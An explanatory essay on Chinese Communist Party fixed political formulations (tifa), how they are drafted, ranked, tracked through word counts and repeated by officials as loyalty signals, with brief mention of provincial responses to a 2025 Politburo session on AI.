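# Fixed political formulations (tifa) and campaign-style mobilization in Chinese governance, and what they reveal about AI risk policy

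## Background on the Party, its officials and its fixed phrases

The Chinese Communist Party, which has ruled China since 1949, does much of its governing through set phrases. The Chinese term is *tifa* (提法), usually translated as "formulation". The leadership fixes the wording and expects officials and the media to repeat it unchanged. Some formulations open with a number, such as the "three represents", while others read like ordinary policy prose. The leadership uses them to rank its priorities and announce changes in policy, and officials repeat them to show that they are following the leadership.

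"Correct guidance of public opinion" is a typical case. After the crackdown on the student protests of June 1989, the Party's propaganda department ordered the press to uphold it, because it had concluded that sympathetic coverage had helped the protests spread. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader since 2012, repeated the phrase in a speech on media policy in February 2016. In September 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, put a shortened version in its rules for chat groups on services such as WeChat, under which providers and users "must adhere to correct guidance". *Speaking Politics*, part of a glossary by the China Media Project, a research group that studies official language, traces the phrase through these uses.

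By then, a phrase meant for newspaper editors applied to anyone in a family chat group. It is harder to tell whether the phrase itself had any effect. Xi's speech may have prompted the regulator to write new rules, or the regulator may have wanted those rules anyway and added the phrase because official texts are supposed to contain it. The same doubt applies to the leadership's warnings about artificial intelligence, and resolving it takes some knowledge of who issues these phrases, who has to repeat them and what kinds of documents they appear in.

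### The Party above the state

China has a cabinet, ministries, courts and a legislature. A Party organization operates alongside these institutions at every level down to the small town, and its head outranks the head of the local government. A provincial Party secretary outranks the governor, and a city's Party secretary outranks the mayor. The Party has 100.3 million members, about 7 per cent of the population, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The Party claims leadership over every field of activity and leaves administration to the government.

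Power in the Party is concentrated in a few people at the top. The National Congress meets every five years and elects the Central Committee, which has 205 full members and meets at least once a year in a session called a plenum. Twenty-three of its members sit on the Politburo. Seven of those form the Politburo Standing Committee, the country's highest decision-making body, which Xi heads as General Secretary.

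The seven also hold the top state posts. Li Qiang, the second-ranking member, is premier and runs the State Council, China's cabinet. Zhao Leji, the third, chairs the legislature, the National People's Congress, whose nearly 3,000 delegates all come from candidate lists the Party draws up. Lawrence (2021), in *China's Political System in Charts*, judged that Xi's 2018 reorganization strengthened the Party at the expense of the state.

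Many members of the Central Committee are provincial Party leaders, governors and ministers, as the Hangzhou government's *What to know about key Party meeting* (2025) explains. Many of the officials who approve a new wording at a plenum are therefore also accountable for carrying it out.

### Officials and the centre's view of them

In Party usage, a cadre is an official whose appointment, assessment and promotion the Party controls. The Organization Department, the Party's personnel agency, recruits and trains cadres and assigns them to posts across Party and state. Each level generally manages the leading posts one level down, so the centre manages those in the provinces, the provinces those in the cities, and the cities those in the counties. Superiors set targets for the officials below them on matters such as growth, pollution and public order, and grade them on the results. Missing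 any one of a few key targets can cancel good marks on all the others.

Loyalty also counts, and in some jobs it comes first. After a propaganda conference in August 2018, a commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, asked propaganda officials to treat "loyalty and reliability as the first standard", in the China Media Project's translation. Besides being graded, officials can be investigated by the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which looks into corruption and other breaches of discipline by Party members. High rank does not protect them, and the Party expelled 12 members of its Central Committee between the congress of October 2022 and April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

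None of this lets leaders in Beijing see what a county office does day to day. In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the American research organization RAND, Wang (2025) treats this as a principal-agent problem. The leadership (the principal) depends on cadres (the agents) whose interests and information differ from its own, so it cannot be certain that they are doing what it asked. Several layers of government separate the Politburo from the officials who enforce its decisions, and officials at each layer have reasons to send good news upward.

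The Party responds partly by supervising language. Party committees must hold regular group study sessions, which routinely cover new formulations, and ordinary members must attend at least once a quarter. Under Xi, the Party also checks its organs' regulations and policy documents against authoritative positions, including Xi's speeches, according to Wang, who cites work by the China scholar Holly Snape.

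Fixed phrases appeal to superiors because they are easy to check. A superior in Beijing can tell whether a county's report contains the approved phrase by reading it. Finding out whether the county has closed an unsafe mine takes an inspection, which is arranged by the officials with something to hide. But because drafters need the phrase to pass these checks, its repetition is weak evidence that it changed anything else in the text.

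### Which documents bind and which only guide

Chinese official texts have a political rank and a legal rank, and the two do not match. Party documents carry the most political weight but are not law. The texts that an inspector can enforce against a company have much lower political rank. To change anything outside the Party, a phrase usually has to pass from a Party document into a law, a rule, a mandatory standard, or somebody's budget or targets.

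| Text | Who issues it | What force it has |
|---|---|---|
| Congress report | The outgoing Central Committee, every five years | Binds Party members politically; not law |
| Plenum decision | The Central Committee | Binds Party members politically; not law |
| Five-year plan | The State Council, on the Central Committee's recommendations; the legislature approves it | Mostly guides; some targets bind governments |
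| Government work report | The premier, each March | Guides ministries and localities for the year |
| Ministry rule | A ministry or similar body | Binds in law, within limits set by higher law |
| Technical standard | Standards authorities, industry bodies or companies | Binds if mandatory; otherwise mostly voluntary |
| Leader's speech | The leader, sometimes only in extracts | No legal force; political weight varies |
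| Readout | Usually Xinhua, the state news agency | None of its own; reports what leaders decided or said |

Observers generally rank the congress report first, and commentary at CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes it as arguably the most authoritative document in the system. It reviews the past five years and sets the official position on every major policy for the next five. According to Wang, its drafters spend about a year on it and receive several thousand suggested revisions. This process gives the report its authority, because the final text records what the leadership as a body has agreed to say. An essay from the China Media Project calls the report, which has run to about 30,000 characters in recent decades, the Party's "general lexicon". After the General Secretary delivers it, the Party has its members and the government study it, a process that ChinaTalk's *20th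 Party Congress Report Crash Course* describes as a long campaign in its own right.

Between congresses the Central Committee acts in the congress's place, and its plenum decisions rank next. A plenum also begins each five-year plan by adopting recommendations, from which the government compiles the full text. The current plan, in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, states at the start that it is based on these recommendations, and describes its purpose as setting out the state's intentions and the government's priorities. Since 2006 the plans have labelled some numerical targets binding, meaning that governments have to meet them, and others only expected. The premier's work report to the legislature also sets goals, but for a single year.

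The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out a separate hierarchy of legal force: the constitution, then laws, then the State Council's administrative regulations, then the rules that ministries make. Article 3 puts all legislation under the Party's leadership, so this hierarchy does not make the law independent of the Party, but it does constrain ministries. Article 91 forbids them to add to the obligations of citizens or companies without grounds in a law or in a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. On paper, then, a ministry cannot use a Party phrase alone to create a new duty for a technology company.

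In practice, ministries and the State Council also issue large numbers of circulars, notices and opinions. These fall outside the Legislation Law and, according to the Law Library of Congress (2014), should not have the force of law. Teaching slides from the University of Würzburg describe many such directives as effectively law, because recipients treat them as law. Some directives clearly permit or forbid something, while others are vague, which leaves local officials room to experiment.

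A mandatory technical standard affects a company more directly than a congress report does. The *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), translated by the European standards project SESEC, prohibits companies from making, selling, importing or supplying a product that fails a mandatory standard. The state only encourages the use of recommended standards, but a company that follows one must disclose it and is civilly liable if its products then fall short.

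Leaders' speeches are the hardest texts to rank by authority. They have no legal force, and the Party has not always adopted even Xi's positions immediately. In 2014 he argued in three prominent speeches that national security deserved equal standing with economic development, which the Party had called its top priority since 2002. The 2015 plenum and the five-year plan that followed still put development first, and a plenum did not adopt an "integrated approach to development and security" until 2020. Wang interprets the six-year gap as quiet resistance among other leaders, but concedes that no analyst could have known this from public sources in 2014. Although the resistance is an inference, the sequence of events supports his ranking of collectively approved texts above any individual leader's speech.

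Outsiders often know a speech or a meeting only through its readout, the official summary. When the leadership held a conference on foreign affairs in December 2023, Xinhua published an account with details of Xi's address and the *People's Daily* reprinted it the next day. Such a readout is good evidence of what the leadership wanted officials to hear, but it leaves out any argument that took place in the meeting.

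### Formulations, slogans and campaigns

The wording adopted in 2020 shows how a formulation differs from an ordinary phrase. Xi had tried several versions in 2014, including "equal emphasis on development and security", but none spread. Using a national database, Wang counted 40 references to the integrated approach in Chinese newspapers in 2019, 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021. He gives four marks of a formulation. It expresses a political judgement in words that nobody may change; it comes from a leader or institution with the authority to issue it; the Party distributes it to its own organs; and it often names or settles a tension between two goals, here growth and security. Scholars have studied the insistence on exact wording for decades, notably Michael Schoenhals, who in 1992 analysed such language as a form of power. Officials respond to a new formulation by publicly endorsing the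 leadership's line, a practice called declaring one's stance (*biaotai*, 表态).

A slogan is a short formulation meant for wide repetition. One example from the security policy in Tibet is "Every village a fortress, everyone a watchman", which Human Rights Watch (2017) included in a glossary of official terms used there. It is easier to remember than the text of a five-year plan, and villagers can understand from it what the authorities expect without having read a plan.

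In campaign-style mobilization, the authorities suspend routine procedure and concentrate officials, money and attention on one goal for a limited time. They often launch the campaign with a phrase. The Great Leap Forward, which Mao Zedong began in 1958, is the extreme example. Local officials pulled peasants out of the fields to make steel in backyard furnaces, and famine followed. The Party had resolved in 1956 to hold a congress every five years, but the next one did not meet until 1969, a delay the China Media Project attributes partly to the Leap and the famine. Campaigns since Mao's death have mostly been narrower and have run through the bureaucracy.

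Bottom-line thinking (底线思维) is Xi's formulation for preparing for the worst case while working for the best. The "bottom line" here is an outcome that officials must not let happen, not a company's net profit. Officials apply the phrase to debt, natural disasters, epidemics, foreign policy and now AI, so its use in a text on any of these subjects does not by itself indicate special alarm.

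## How the Party fixes, ranks and retires a formulation

Leaders and their staff first argue over several possible wordings of a formulation in internal (*neibu*) documents. According to Wang, they release a wording to the open press only once they have at least the appearance of a consensus. Outside think tanks and advisers also compete to supply the leadership with snappy phrases, as the sinologist Geremie Barmé describes in *New China Newspeak*, a 2012 essay republished in his online journal China Heritage.

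Some of this competition takes place in public. Before the 2017 congress, observers expected Xi to receive a "banner term", the phrase that sums up a leader's contribution to Party doctrine. The magazine *Party Building Research* argued for "Xi Jinping Thought", as a commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted at the time. The congress adopted a longer version, "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era", and wrote it into the Party's constitution.

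The Party can take more than a decade to settle the exact words of a formulation. *Speaking in Formulae* (Zlotea, 2020) follows one phrase from January 1990, when the senior leader Li Ruihuan wrote of a "socialist culture which has Chinese characteristics". Jiang Zemin, then General Secretary, used it in July 1991. At the 2002 congress Jiang dropped the verb "to have", a single character in Chinese, and "socialist culture with Chinese characteristics" became the standard wording.

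A phrase's first appearance in print is a poor guide to when it became a formulation. "Fine traditional culture" is now almost compulsory in official talk about China's past. Zlotea found the phrase's first use in the *People's Daily* in a December 1959 article about German culture. A writer in the paper first applied it to China in 1983, and it became common only after 2012, when Xi took it up.

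The Party also ranks its formulations, partly through the nouns it chooses. Its constitution lists Mao Zedong Thought and Deng Xiaoping Theory, followed by the Three Represents and the Scientific Outlook on Development, which came from Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao but do not carry their names. The Party gave Xi's formulation both his name and the word "thought" while he was still in office, which Zlotea takes as a sign of how much power he holds. Wang argues that a formulation's importance comes from its placement in Party documents and can't be judged by how often a speech repeats it.

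Officials who get ahead of the leadership can find their wording withdrawn. In November 2017 the *Qianxinan Daily*, the Party newspaper of a small prefecture in Guizhou province, printed Xi's portrait on its front page with a caption calling him "Great Leader", a title with no precedent except Mao. The newspaper seems to have acted without approval from the top. The China Media Project later found that a page with different content and layout had replaced the front page in digital archives. On 25 August 2019 the *People's Daily* used another title that recalled the cult of Mao, calling Xi "the people's leader" in a front-page headline. According to the China Media Project's *The "People's Leader" Rises Again* (2020), the Party had apparently approved that title the same month at Beidaihe, the seaside resort where its leaders meet in summer.

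### Schoenhals on wording as a form of power

Once the leadership has chosen a wording, the Party gets editors and officials to use it mainly through circulars, known as "redheads" for their red headings. *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (Schoenhals 1992) is the classic study of this process. The Party's central bodies issued circulars frequently, and many dealt with terminology. Officials had a saying that a formulation one millimetre off the mark would put the theory wrong by a thousand kilometres. Mao similarly said in 1963 that with "one single [correct] formulation" the whole nation would flourish, and that with a single incorrect one it would decline.

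Schoenhals argues that this kind of control is a form of power that works by restricting what people may say. An approved term usually contains a judgement, which anyone who has to use the term must also accept. An editor who may discuss press policy only in terms of "correct guidance", for example, has no approved way to propose that newspapers report without guidance. The restriction also applies inside the Party. The political scientist Joseph Fewsmith, whom Wang quotes, observes that members who want to launch a new policy must challenge the existing formulation, which makes their disagreement visible. Fixed language therefore mostly helps people who already have power, because they can change the wording and everyone else has to follow it.

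Schoenhals argues, more contentiously, that ideology is secondary to the bureaucracy that writes the circulars and supervises compliance with them. Party leaders call their formulations "scientific", but Schoenhals says they approve a formulation because they find it "politically useful and clever". Robert Barnett, a scholar of Tibet, quotes this passage in an essay on China Heritage. If Schoenhals is right, an official phrase is better evidence of what leaders want to achieve by using it than of what they believe. Readers therefore cannot tell from the wording alone whether a warning about some danger is sincere.

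One of his cases shows how informal the supervision could be. In the 1950s Hu Qiaomu, Mao's secretary and one of the Party's chief ghost-writers, directed the *People's Daily*. Each morning Hu went through the paper while eating his rice gruel, and a junior editor wrote down his comments. Remarks he made this way in 1955 reappeared in 1978 as guidelines for newspaper work. The case supports the view that officials, more than doctrine, shaped the language, and it suggests that some of the rules began as one man's opinions.

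### How a phrase spreads and wears out

The Party's main slogan on stability took about eight years to get from a leader's conversation to a congress report. Marinelli (2013), in *Jiang Zemin’s Discourse on Intellectuals*, traces it to Deng Xiaoping, who told President George H. W. Bush in February 1989 that China's overriding need was for stability. Deng also coined the slogan "stability overrides everything else", which the *People's Daily* used as the title of an editorial on 4 June 1990, the first anniversary of the crackdown in Beijing. Jiang Zemin told the 1997 congress that "without stability, nothing can be achieved", and repeated the line in a speech the following year. Jiang's name became attached to the slogan, although Deng had said nearly the same thing to Bush.

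After a phrase reaches an authoritative text, academics and Party writers explain it in newspapers and in Party journals such as *Qiushi*, but their explanations do not always make it clearer. In January 2017 the central offices of the Party and the government jointly issued guidelines on China's "fine traditional culture", which set a 2025 deadline for establishing a basic system to pass it on. The guidelines were vague about which traditions counted as fine. Zlotea suggests that writers avoid specifics because calling Confucianism or Buddhism "fine tradition" would have political consequences. The vagueness makes the phrase safe to repeat, but officials who repeat it commit themselves to very little.

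In Marinelli's account, the Party under Mao taught people a complete vocabulary that was supposed to match reality. After Mao, he argues, that vocabulary went through a "hollowing out" that went furthest under Jiang. The Lowy Institute commentator recalled asking staff at Tsinghua University in the early 2000s who or what the Three Represents were. A common answer was Mao, Deng and Jiang, but the phrase refers to three things that the Party claims to represent. The anecdote is weak evidence about the general public and no evidence about cadres, who had to study the phrase.

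A phrase can fail to spread even when a minister promotes it. In the summer of 2020 Foreign Minister Wang Yi promoted "Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy", a specialized version of the banner term, and a research centre opened to study it. According to the China Media Project, its use had levelled off by September, while "Xi Jinping Thought on Rule of Law" surged later that year and into 2021.

### Qian Gang's method

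Qian Gang, a veteran Chinese journalist at the China Media Project, developed the best-known way of tracking such changes. In *Watchwords*, a series he wrote for the project before the 2012 congress, he calls formulations "watchwords" and sorts political terms into four colours by how acceptable they are.

| Colour | Status | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deep red | Left over from the Mao era; still in occasional use | "Class struggle", "dictatorship of the proletariat" |
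| Light red | Current official vocabulary | "Socialism with Chinese characteristics" |
| Light blue | Tolerated in the media; top leaders rarely use it | "Judicial independence" |
| Deep blue | Forbidden | "Separation of powers", "multiparty system" |

The light-blue example is an inference from Qian's remarks elsewhere that Chinese media used "judicial independence" freely while congress reports expressed the idea in other words.

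He then counts how often a term appears in each congress report. Counts since 1977 are roughly comparable because the reports are similar in length and evenly spaced. He also counts the term's yearly appearances in the *People's Daily* and compares Party newspapers with commercial ones. Finally, he interprets the changes. In an essay for the China Media Project, he argues that watchwords "reflect the outcomes of power plays within the Party" and that even a very small change can matter.

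Before the 2012 congress met, Qian published a list of ten terms and explained what the appearance of each would mean. For instance, he would treat the entry of "stability preservation" into the report as a serious sign of political backsliding, and if the hard-line "Four Basic Principles" also became more frequent, he thought nothing else in the report could outweigh the two. Publishing early stopped him from fitting his interpretations to the text afterwards, but it could not show that a struggle among leaders had produced the wording.

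### "Political system reform" from 1987 to 2022

The phrase "political system reform" (政治体制改革) first appeared in a Party congress report in 1987, under the reformist leader Zhao Ziyang, with 12 mentions. Xi's 2022 report was the first since then to omit it, according to the press article *Xi's word counts*.

The decline between those dates was uneven. Qian (2012) found that use of the phrase in the *People's Daily* surged around the 1987 congress, collapsed after the crackdown of June 1989 and had not recovered by 2012. Hu Jintao's 2007 report still contained the phrase, but for the first time since 1987 it was missing from the section headings. Hu also tended to list political reform alongside economic, social and cultural reform, and to add that it must be "unified with" the leadership of the Party. Qian thinks this qualification, which dates from Jiang's time, was meant to hold reform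 back. Hu had not made political reform a topic at any of the 13 plenums he had convened.

By contrast, his premier, Wen Jiabao, mentioned political reform in every one of his eight annual work reports to the legislature, and in 2010 he raised it seven times within weeks. The Central Propaganda Department responded by strictly limiting coverage. Sina Weibo, a microblogging service similar to Twitter, blocked both the full phrase and its short form. Users could not post words that the premier was using in public, so the phrase is hard to fit into a scheme that gives each term one colour.

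In the first half of 2012 Qian counted 31 *People's Daily* articles containing the phrase and 781 articles online. He concluded that the Party press was cold towards political reform while interest elsewhere had reached a new high. The comparison is rough because it sets one newspaper against many websites. The fall in the phrase's use in the *People's Daily* since 1987 is better evidence of the Party's attitude. In *Reading Chinese politics in 2014*, Qian (2014) described a "hardening" of political language that affected virtually all the reform terms he had once classed as light blue.

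The counts get the direction of change right but are a poor guide to its timing. By Qian's own account, the leaders who pushed for political reform in the 1980s had failed by 1989, yet the phrase remained in congress reports for almost three decades after that. An analyst who waited for it to disappear would have recognized the change far too late. The reports dropped the section heading 15 years before they dropped the phrase, and the phrase's use in the *People's Daily* collapsed even earlier.

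### Barmé and the longer history of the language

Barmé covers much of the same language as Schoenhals but approaches it through literary and cultural history. In the 1980s, some Chinese journalists and novelists used the term "New China Newspeak" (新華文體) for the official prose they were trying to keep out of their own writing. Barmé describes this prose as a mixture of the magazine style that the reformer Liang Qichao made popular in the late nineteenth century, the language of imperial paperwork, translations of Soviet texts, and the militarized Chinese of Manchukuo, the state that Japan set up in the north-east in the 1930s. The style matured in the 1940s with help from Mao's ghost-writers, including Hu Qiaomu, and has since picked up the jargon of free-market economics. Barmé therefore objects to the label "Maospeak", which ties the style to one author and one period.

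Barmé says that New China Newspeak overlaps with the formalized language of Chinese politics but is not quite the same. Both scholars think the Party uses language to limit what people can express, but they explain the persistence of that language differently. Schoenhals studies individual formulations and the offices that enforce them, while Barmé studies a whole way of writing, much of it older than the People's Republic, which people also adopt without instructions. Petitioners, for example, often write to the authorities in this style, and those who favour it feel it gives their words weight.

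This affects how much an analyst can conclude from a change of wording. If a circular has fixed a phrase, a change probably means that someone in authority decided on it, but if the phrase is just part of the general style, the drafter may have picked a familiar expression without thinking. Most official documents contain both kinds of language, sometimes in the same sentence. Wang's four marks of a formulation help to distinguish them.

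### How deliberate the wording is

Qian goes further and holds that formulations are "always used deliberately, never profligately". For the most important phrases, there is good evidence that leaders and their allies fight over the wording. Wang cites two classic cases. In 1978 Party members argued over whether practice, rather than Mao's instructions, was the test of truth, and in 1999 they argued over whether "peace and development" still described the world China faced. Wen Jiabao's conflict with the propaganda authorities is a third case, and the six years it took Xi to get his wording on development and security adopted may be a fourth.

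In the first three cases, there is evidence of the dispute beyond the phrase itself, in rival articles, rival speeches or censorship. Most changes of wording have no such evidence. The analyst infers a struggle from the new wording and then uses that struggle to explain the wording, which is circular.

One phrase that Qian tracks shows why changes in wording are hard to interpret. The principle that the Party must act within the constitution and the law entered the congress report in 1987, dropped out in 1992, returned in 1997, disappeared again in 2002 and came back in 2007. Jiang Zemin was General Secretary for the 1992, 1997 and 2002 reports, so if every change records the outcome of a power play, the principle's supporters lost, won and lost again under him. That may have happened, or successive drafting teams may not have treated the phrase as essential.

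Schoenhals found that drafting could be haphazard. He interviewed former ghost-writers, and in his account of the group that worked for Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor until 1971, Lin barely worked with his writers and chance played a large part in the process. The Party press could be inconsistent too. A 1975 Central Intelligence Agency assessment, which Wang cites, noted that the Party's official newspaper had been known to publish two articles with opposite views on the same subject in one issue. Wang believes that the signal from official media has become stronger under Xi, so such inconsistency may now be less of a problem.

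Analysts can also read too much into details. On 14 May 2012 the *People's Daily* devoted a page to political reform and printed two phrases in large block type, "Protecting rights" and "Checking power". Qian saw nothing momentous in the articles, but he recognized Wen's ideas in the phrases and wondered whether they were new watchwords. By 2014 he was writing instead about how political language was hardening.

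Word counts can also mislead. "Reform and Opening" became much more frequent in the *People's Daily* in 2018, which Hong Kong Free Press (2019) attributed to the policy's fortieth anniversary. Counts across all media are even less reliable over long periods because the media have grown so much. Alice Miller, who spent decades analysing official Chinese texts, reported in a 2018 article for the Hoover Institution that Chinese television stations broadcast 65,954 hours of news in 1985 and 2,520,624 hours in 2015. A phrase could therefore reach many more viewers in 2015 without being any more important to the leadership. Statistical text models can correct for the volume of text, but not for every other problem.

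Analysts count words after each congress, and David Bandurski, in *Buzzword Babble*, made fun of the experts who rushed to measure Xi's 2022 report. Some of their numbers were still informative. The word "security" appeared 91 times, compared with 35 in Hu's 2012 report, which fits the wording on development and security that the Party had adopted in 2020. But "the Party's leadership" appeared 16 times in Xi's 2017 report, and The Diplomat (2017) pointed out that the last report to match that figure was Zhao Ziyang's in 1987, which made political reform a central item on the Party's agenda. An analyst has to read the sentences in which the phrase occurs to tell the two reports apart.

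## How repeating a formulation disciplines officials

Once the leadership has fixed a formulation, officials at every level have to use it where their superiors will notice. They usually begin with a declaration of stance (*biaotai*). A provincial Party secretary calls a meeting, endorses the new line and promises to carry it out, and the provincial newspaper reports what he said. Cities and counties then hold their own meetings. Few townships have much influence abroad, but even their leaders took up the theme of "soft power" after Hu Jintao spoke of building it in his 2007 congress report, according to the China Media Project.

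Study meetings and written reports follow. China Digital Times, a website that monitors Chinese media, recorded that a campaign under Xi called "two studies and one action" required the members of every Party branch to study his speeches and the Party's constitution and rules. Superiors can then compare their subordinates by who used the phrase, how prominently and how soon. An official who omits it stands out among colleagues who used it at once. His superiors also decide his next post, so he has a reason to comply even if he has never heard of anyone being punished for an omission.

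The link between repetition and careers is the hardest part to verify, because the Party makes personnel decisions in private. Researchers have mostly studied the repetition, which is public, and asked which officials repeat formulations most.

### Shih on slogans as tests of loyalty

The best-known study of this kind is "'Nauseating' Displays of Loyalty," a 2008 paper by the political scientist Victor Shih on provincial officials' praise for Jiang Zemin's Three Represents. A leader can't find out which followers would stay with him in a crisis just by asking, because they would all say yes. Shih argued that a leader learns more from public praise because the official gives something up by offering it.

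In *Changing Manners of Displaying Loyalties through Ideological Campaigns in post-Deng China*, Zeng describes two risks an official takes by fawning on a leader. Colleagues may despise him for it, because the Party adopted norms against personality cults after Mao's death. Rival factions are also unlikely to recruit him if his patron falls. By accepting both risks, he ties his career to his patron's.

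Shih tested the idea on the official newspapers of 22 provinces from 2000 to 2004. Each province's Party committee controls its newspaper, so the coverage is a reasonable measure of how eager the provincial leadership wanted to appear. He found that newspapers in provinces governed by Jiang's protégés were more likely to echo the Three Represents. He concluded that the campaign helped Jiang monitor his followers and so protect himself against a coup.

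Zeng found the opposite in a study of three slogans, rather than one, across every province except Shandong from 2005 to 2012. Hu Jintao's protégés were less likely than officials with weaker connections to echo Hu's Scientific Outlook on Development. Jiang's associates from Shanghai were less likely to echo either Hu's slogan or the Three Represents, but this second result is less telling because Jiang had already retired by then.

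Zeng's explanation is that a known protégé has other ways to prove himself, such as voting with his patron in the Central Committee or protecting the businesses of his patron's family. An official without connections has few other chances to win the leader's favour. Zeng therefore thinks Hu's campaigns served to recruit new followers, while Jiang, who came to power suddenly in 1989 without a base of his own, had more need to check the loyalty of the followers he had.

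Both explanations are plausible for their periods. But together they imply that a leader's protégés may echo him either more or less than other officials do, so an outsider cannot tell from a province's enthusiasm which faction runs it. Neither finding shows that echoing a slogan won anyone a promotion.

### Why an embarrassing phrase is a better test

A phrase can reveal loyalty when saying it harms disloyal officials more than loyal ones. Suppose that the leader's favour is worth 10 to any official, and that the harm from calling the leader a genius is 2 for a loyal official, who half believes it and never meant to join another faction, and 15 for a disloyal one. Only the loyal official will say it, so the leader can tell them apart. If the leader instead asks them to endorse flood prevention, the harm to either is close to zero, so both will endorse it and the leader learns nothing about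 their loyalty.

This is why absurd praise can be more useful to a leader than reasonable praise. According to the Australian magazine Inside Story, the political scientist Xavier Marquez argues that an official shows loyalty by accepting humiliation, and that more grotesque praise is a more credible sign of that loyalty.

The test stops working when the rewards become too large. If the leader's favour is worth 20, or if he punishes silence, the disloyal official will praise him too. In *Unscrupulous Flattery* (2020), Marquez calls the result "flattery inflation". As opportunists copy the loyal, the existing praise becomes a weaker sign of loyalty, and anyone who wants to stand out needs more extravagant praise. The prefectural newspaper that called Xi "Great Leader" in 2017 may have been trying to stand out in this way.

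Marquez was responding to a formal model by Charles Crabtree, Holger Kern and David Siegel, who argue that a dictator can use opportunists too. Someone willing to repeat a barefaced lie may also be willing to torture people or seize their property, and a repressive regime needs staff for that work. Marquez doubts that the model fits China under Mao. Lin Biao, a chief promoter of the Mao cult, seems to have had no illusions about Mao, and Mao remained suspicious of the promoters' motives. Marquez thinks the praise served mainly as a weapon in factional fights, because it made collective opposition harder.

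Most formulations in use today are not embarrassing to repeat. An official loses nothing by endorsing an "integrated approach to development and security", and he may well agree with it. Such a phrase is a poor test of personal devotion, but superiors can still use it to check whether he follows instructions promptly.

### Huang on propaganda that need not persuade

Repetition may also affect the people who hear it. Huang (2015) argues that a government can use propaganda to demonstrate its strength even when nobody believes the content. Propaganda on China's scale is expensive, so producing it is credible evidence of the government's resources and capacity. Huang's example is *Xinwen Lianbo*, the state television news, which has kept its stiff format despite many calls for reform.

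Huang tested the argument by surveying students at a Chinese university who had to take political education courses. Only 8.0 per cent said they had studied even somewhat actively for them. The rest listened casually or not at all, crammed before the exams or skipped some classes. Huang measured how much propaganda students had absorbed by how well they remembered the material. He then compared students, controlling for academic standing, family income, Party membership and other factors.

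Students who remembered more were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they were more likely to think the regime strong in maintaining control and less willing to take part in dissent. In a blog post also called *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), Marquez accepted the general conclusion but questioned the mechanism, since more able students might have a more accurate idea of how strong the government is. Huang anticipates part of this objection, because his estimate relies on students of similar academic standing paying different amounts of attention for idiosyncratic reasons. The controls weaken the objection but cannot rule out every other difference between attentive and inattentive students.

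An experiment avoids most of this problem by randomly assigning who sees the propaganda. For *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowd-sourcing website in April 2016 and divided them into four groups. One group saw a poem by a Xinhua editor idolizing Xi and a photograph from his tour of state media that February. Another read an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticized Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Party. A third read a report that 95 per cent of overseas viewers were satisfied with state television's New Year gala, which Chinese internet users had widely ridiculed. The control group read nothing. Huang then asked about their opinions and their willingness to join a "collective walk", a well-understood code word for a protest.

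| Message | Change in opinion of country and government (sum of five answers, each scaled 0 to 1) | Change in willingness to protest (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Poem about Xi | −0.313 | −0.067 |
| Attack on Ren Zhiqiang | −0.203 | −0.084 |
| Report on the gala | −0.053 (not significant) | −0.059 |
| All three together | −0.188 | −0.069 |

The propaganda made people think worse of the government but also less willing to protest against it. The effect on protest was modest, about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and for the poem and the gala separately it was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Some respondents may also have become more careful about what they admitted in a survey. But the result is hard to explain as persuasion, because no subgroup Huang examined became more favourable to the regime.

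Huang studied students and internet users rather than cadres. *Twisted tongue*, an article on propaganda during crises, extends his argument to officials by grouping his work with Shih's as accounts of how crude propaganda helps leaders dominate both the public and junior officials. This extension seems reasonable, because a county official who reads the same phrase in every neighbouring county's newspaper learns that the centre can make all of them print it, whatever he thinks of the phrase.

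### Provincial responses to the Politburo's AI session

At the Politburo's second study session on artificial intelligence, in April 2025, Xi called for AI software and hardware that did not depend on foreign suppliers, among other things. *Directing AI*, from the China Media Project's Lingua Sinica, reported that officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong quickly held special meetings to implement his instructions. Wang Hao, the Party secretary of Zhejiang, used a string of stock phrases about seizing opportunities and gathering strength, then promised to "build a new computing power system and accelerate AI+ initiatives".

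The three provinces have very different economies. Zhejiang, on the east coast, is home to the technology company Alibaba and the AI developer DeepSeek, while Jilin, in the north-east, is better known for cars and grain. Their leaders are unlikely to have independently decided in the same few days that AI needed a special meeting, and the session is the obvious reason for the timing.

The declarations were not necessarily empty. Zhejiang had good commercial reasons to want more computing power before Xi spoke, and Wang may have used the occasion to promote something he already favoured. We can't tell from his declaration alone whether the province changed its plans or just introduced its existing ones differently. The passage that Lingua Sinica quotes is entirely about building and using AI. Provincial leaders can choose which part of a national leader's message to stress, and their choice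 may reveal more than that they responded at all, although one sentence from one secretary is too little to establish a pattern.

### Formalism and performative governance

The system rewards officials for visible compliance, and some do little else. The Party calls this formalism (形式主义). It tends to grow because superiors see officials' meetings and reports, which take time away from working on the problem itself. An article in The Diplomat lists overwork among cadres as one obstacle the leadership faces when it tries to mobilize the country.

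An interview that the State Ethnic Affairs Commission conducted with one of its own officials, Li Changping, before the 2017 congress is an example of formalism. In the excerpts that the China Media Project translated, Li was asked how the commission carried out ideological work. He quoted Xi on the importance of such work, said the commission had given it unprecedented attention and listed principles that it was upholding. His answer was faultless as a declaration of stance, but it described nothing specific that anyone had done.

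Formalism can be dangerous when officials face an urgent problem. In January 2020, as the new coronavirus spread in Wuhan, the city and Hubei province held their annual political meetings. The China Media Project counted 148 pages devoted to the meetings in four major newspapers. On 21 January, after the central authorities had begun their campaign against the epidemic, the province's Party secretary and governor attended an official Spring Festival gala where some performers were reportedly ill. The propaganda account presented their illness as a sign of heroism.

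The political scientist Iza Ding found a related problem in an office under pressure from both the public and above. For *Performative Governance* (2020), she worked as a participant observer in the environmental protection bureau of a southern city she calls Lakeville. Residents were angry about pollution, and the bureau could do little about it. The bureau was weak because it had little political authority, according to MIT Science Impact's review of *The Performative State*, the book that grew out of this research.

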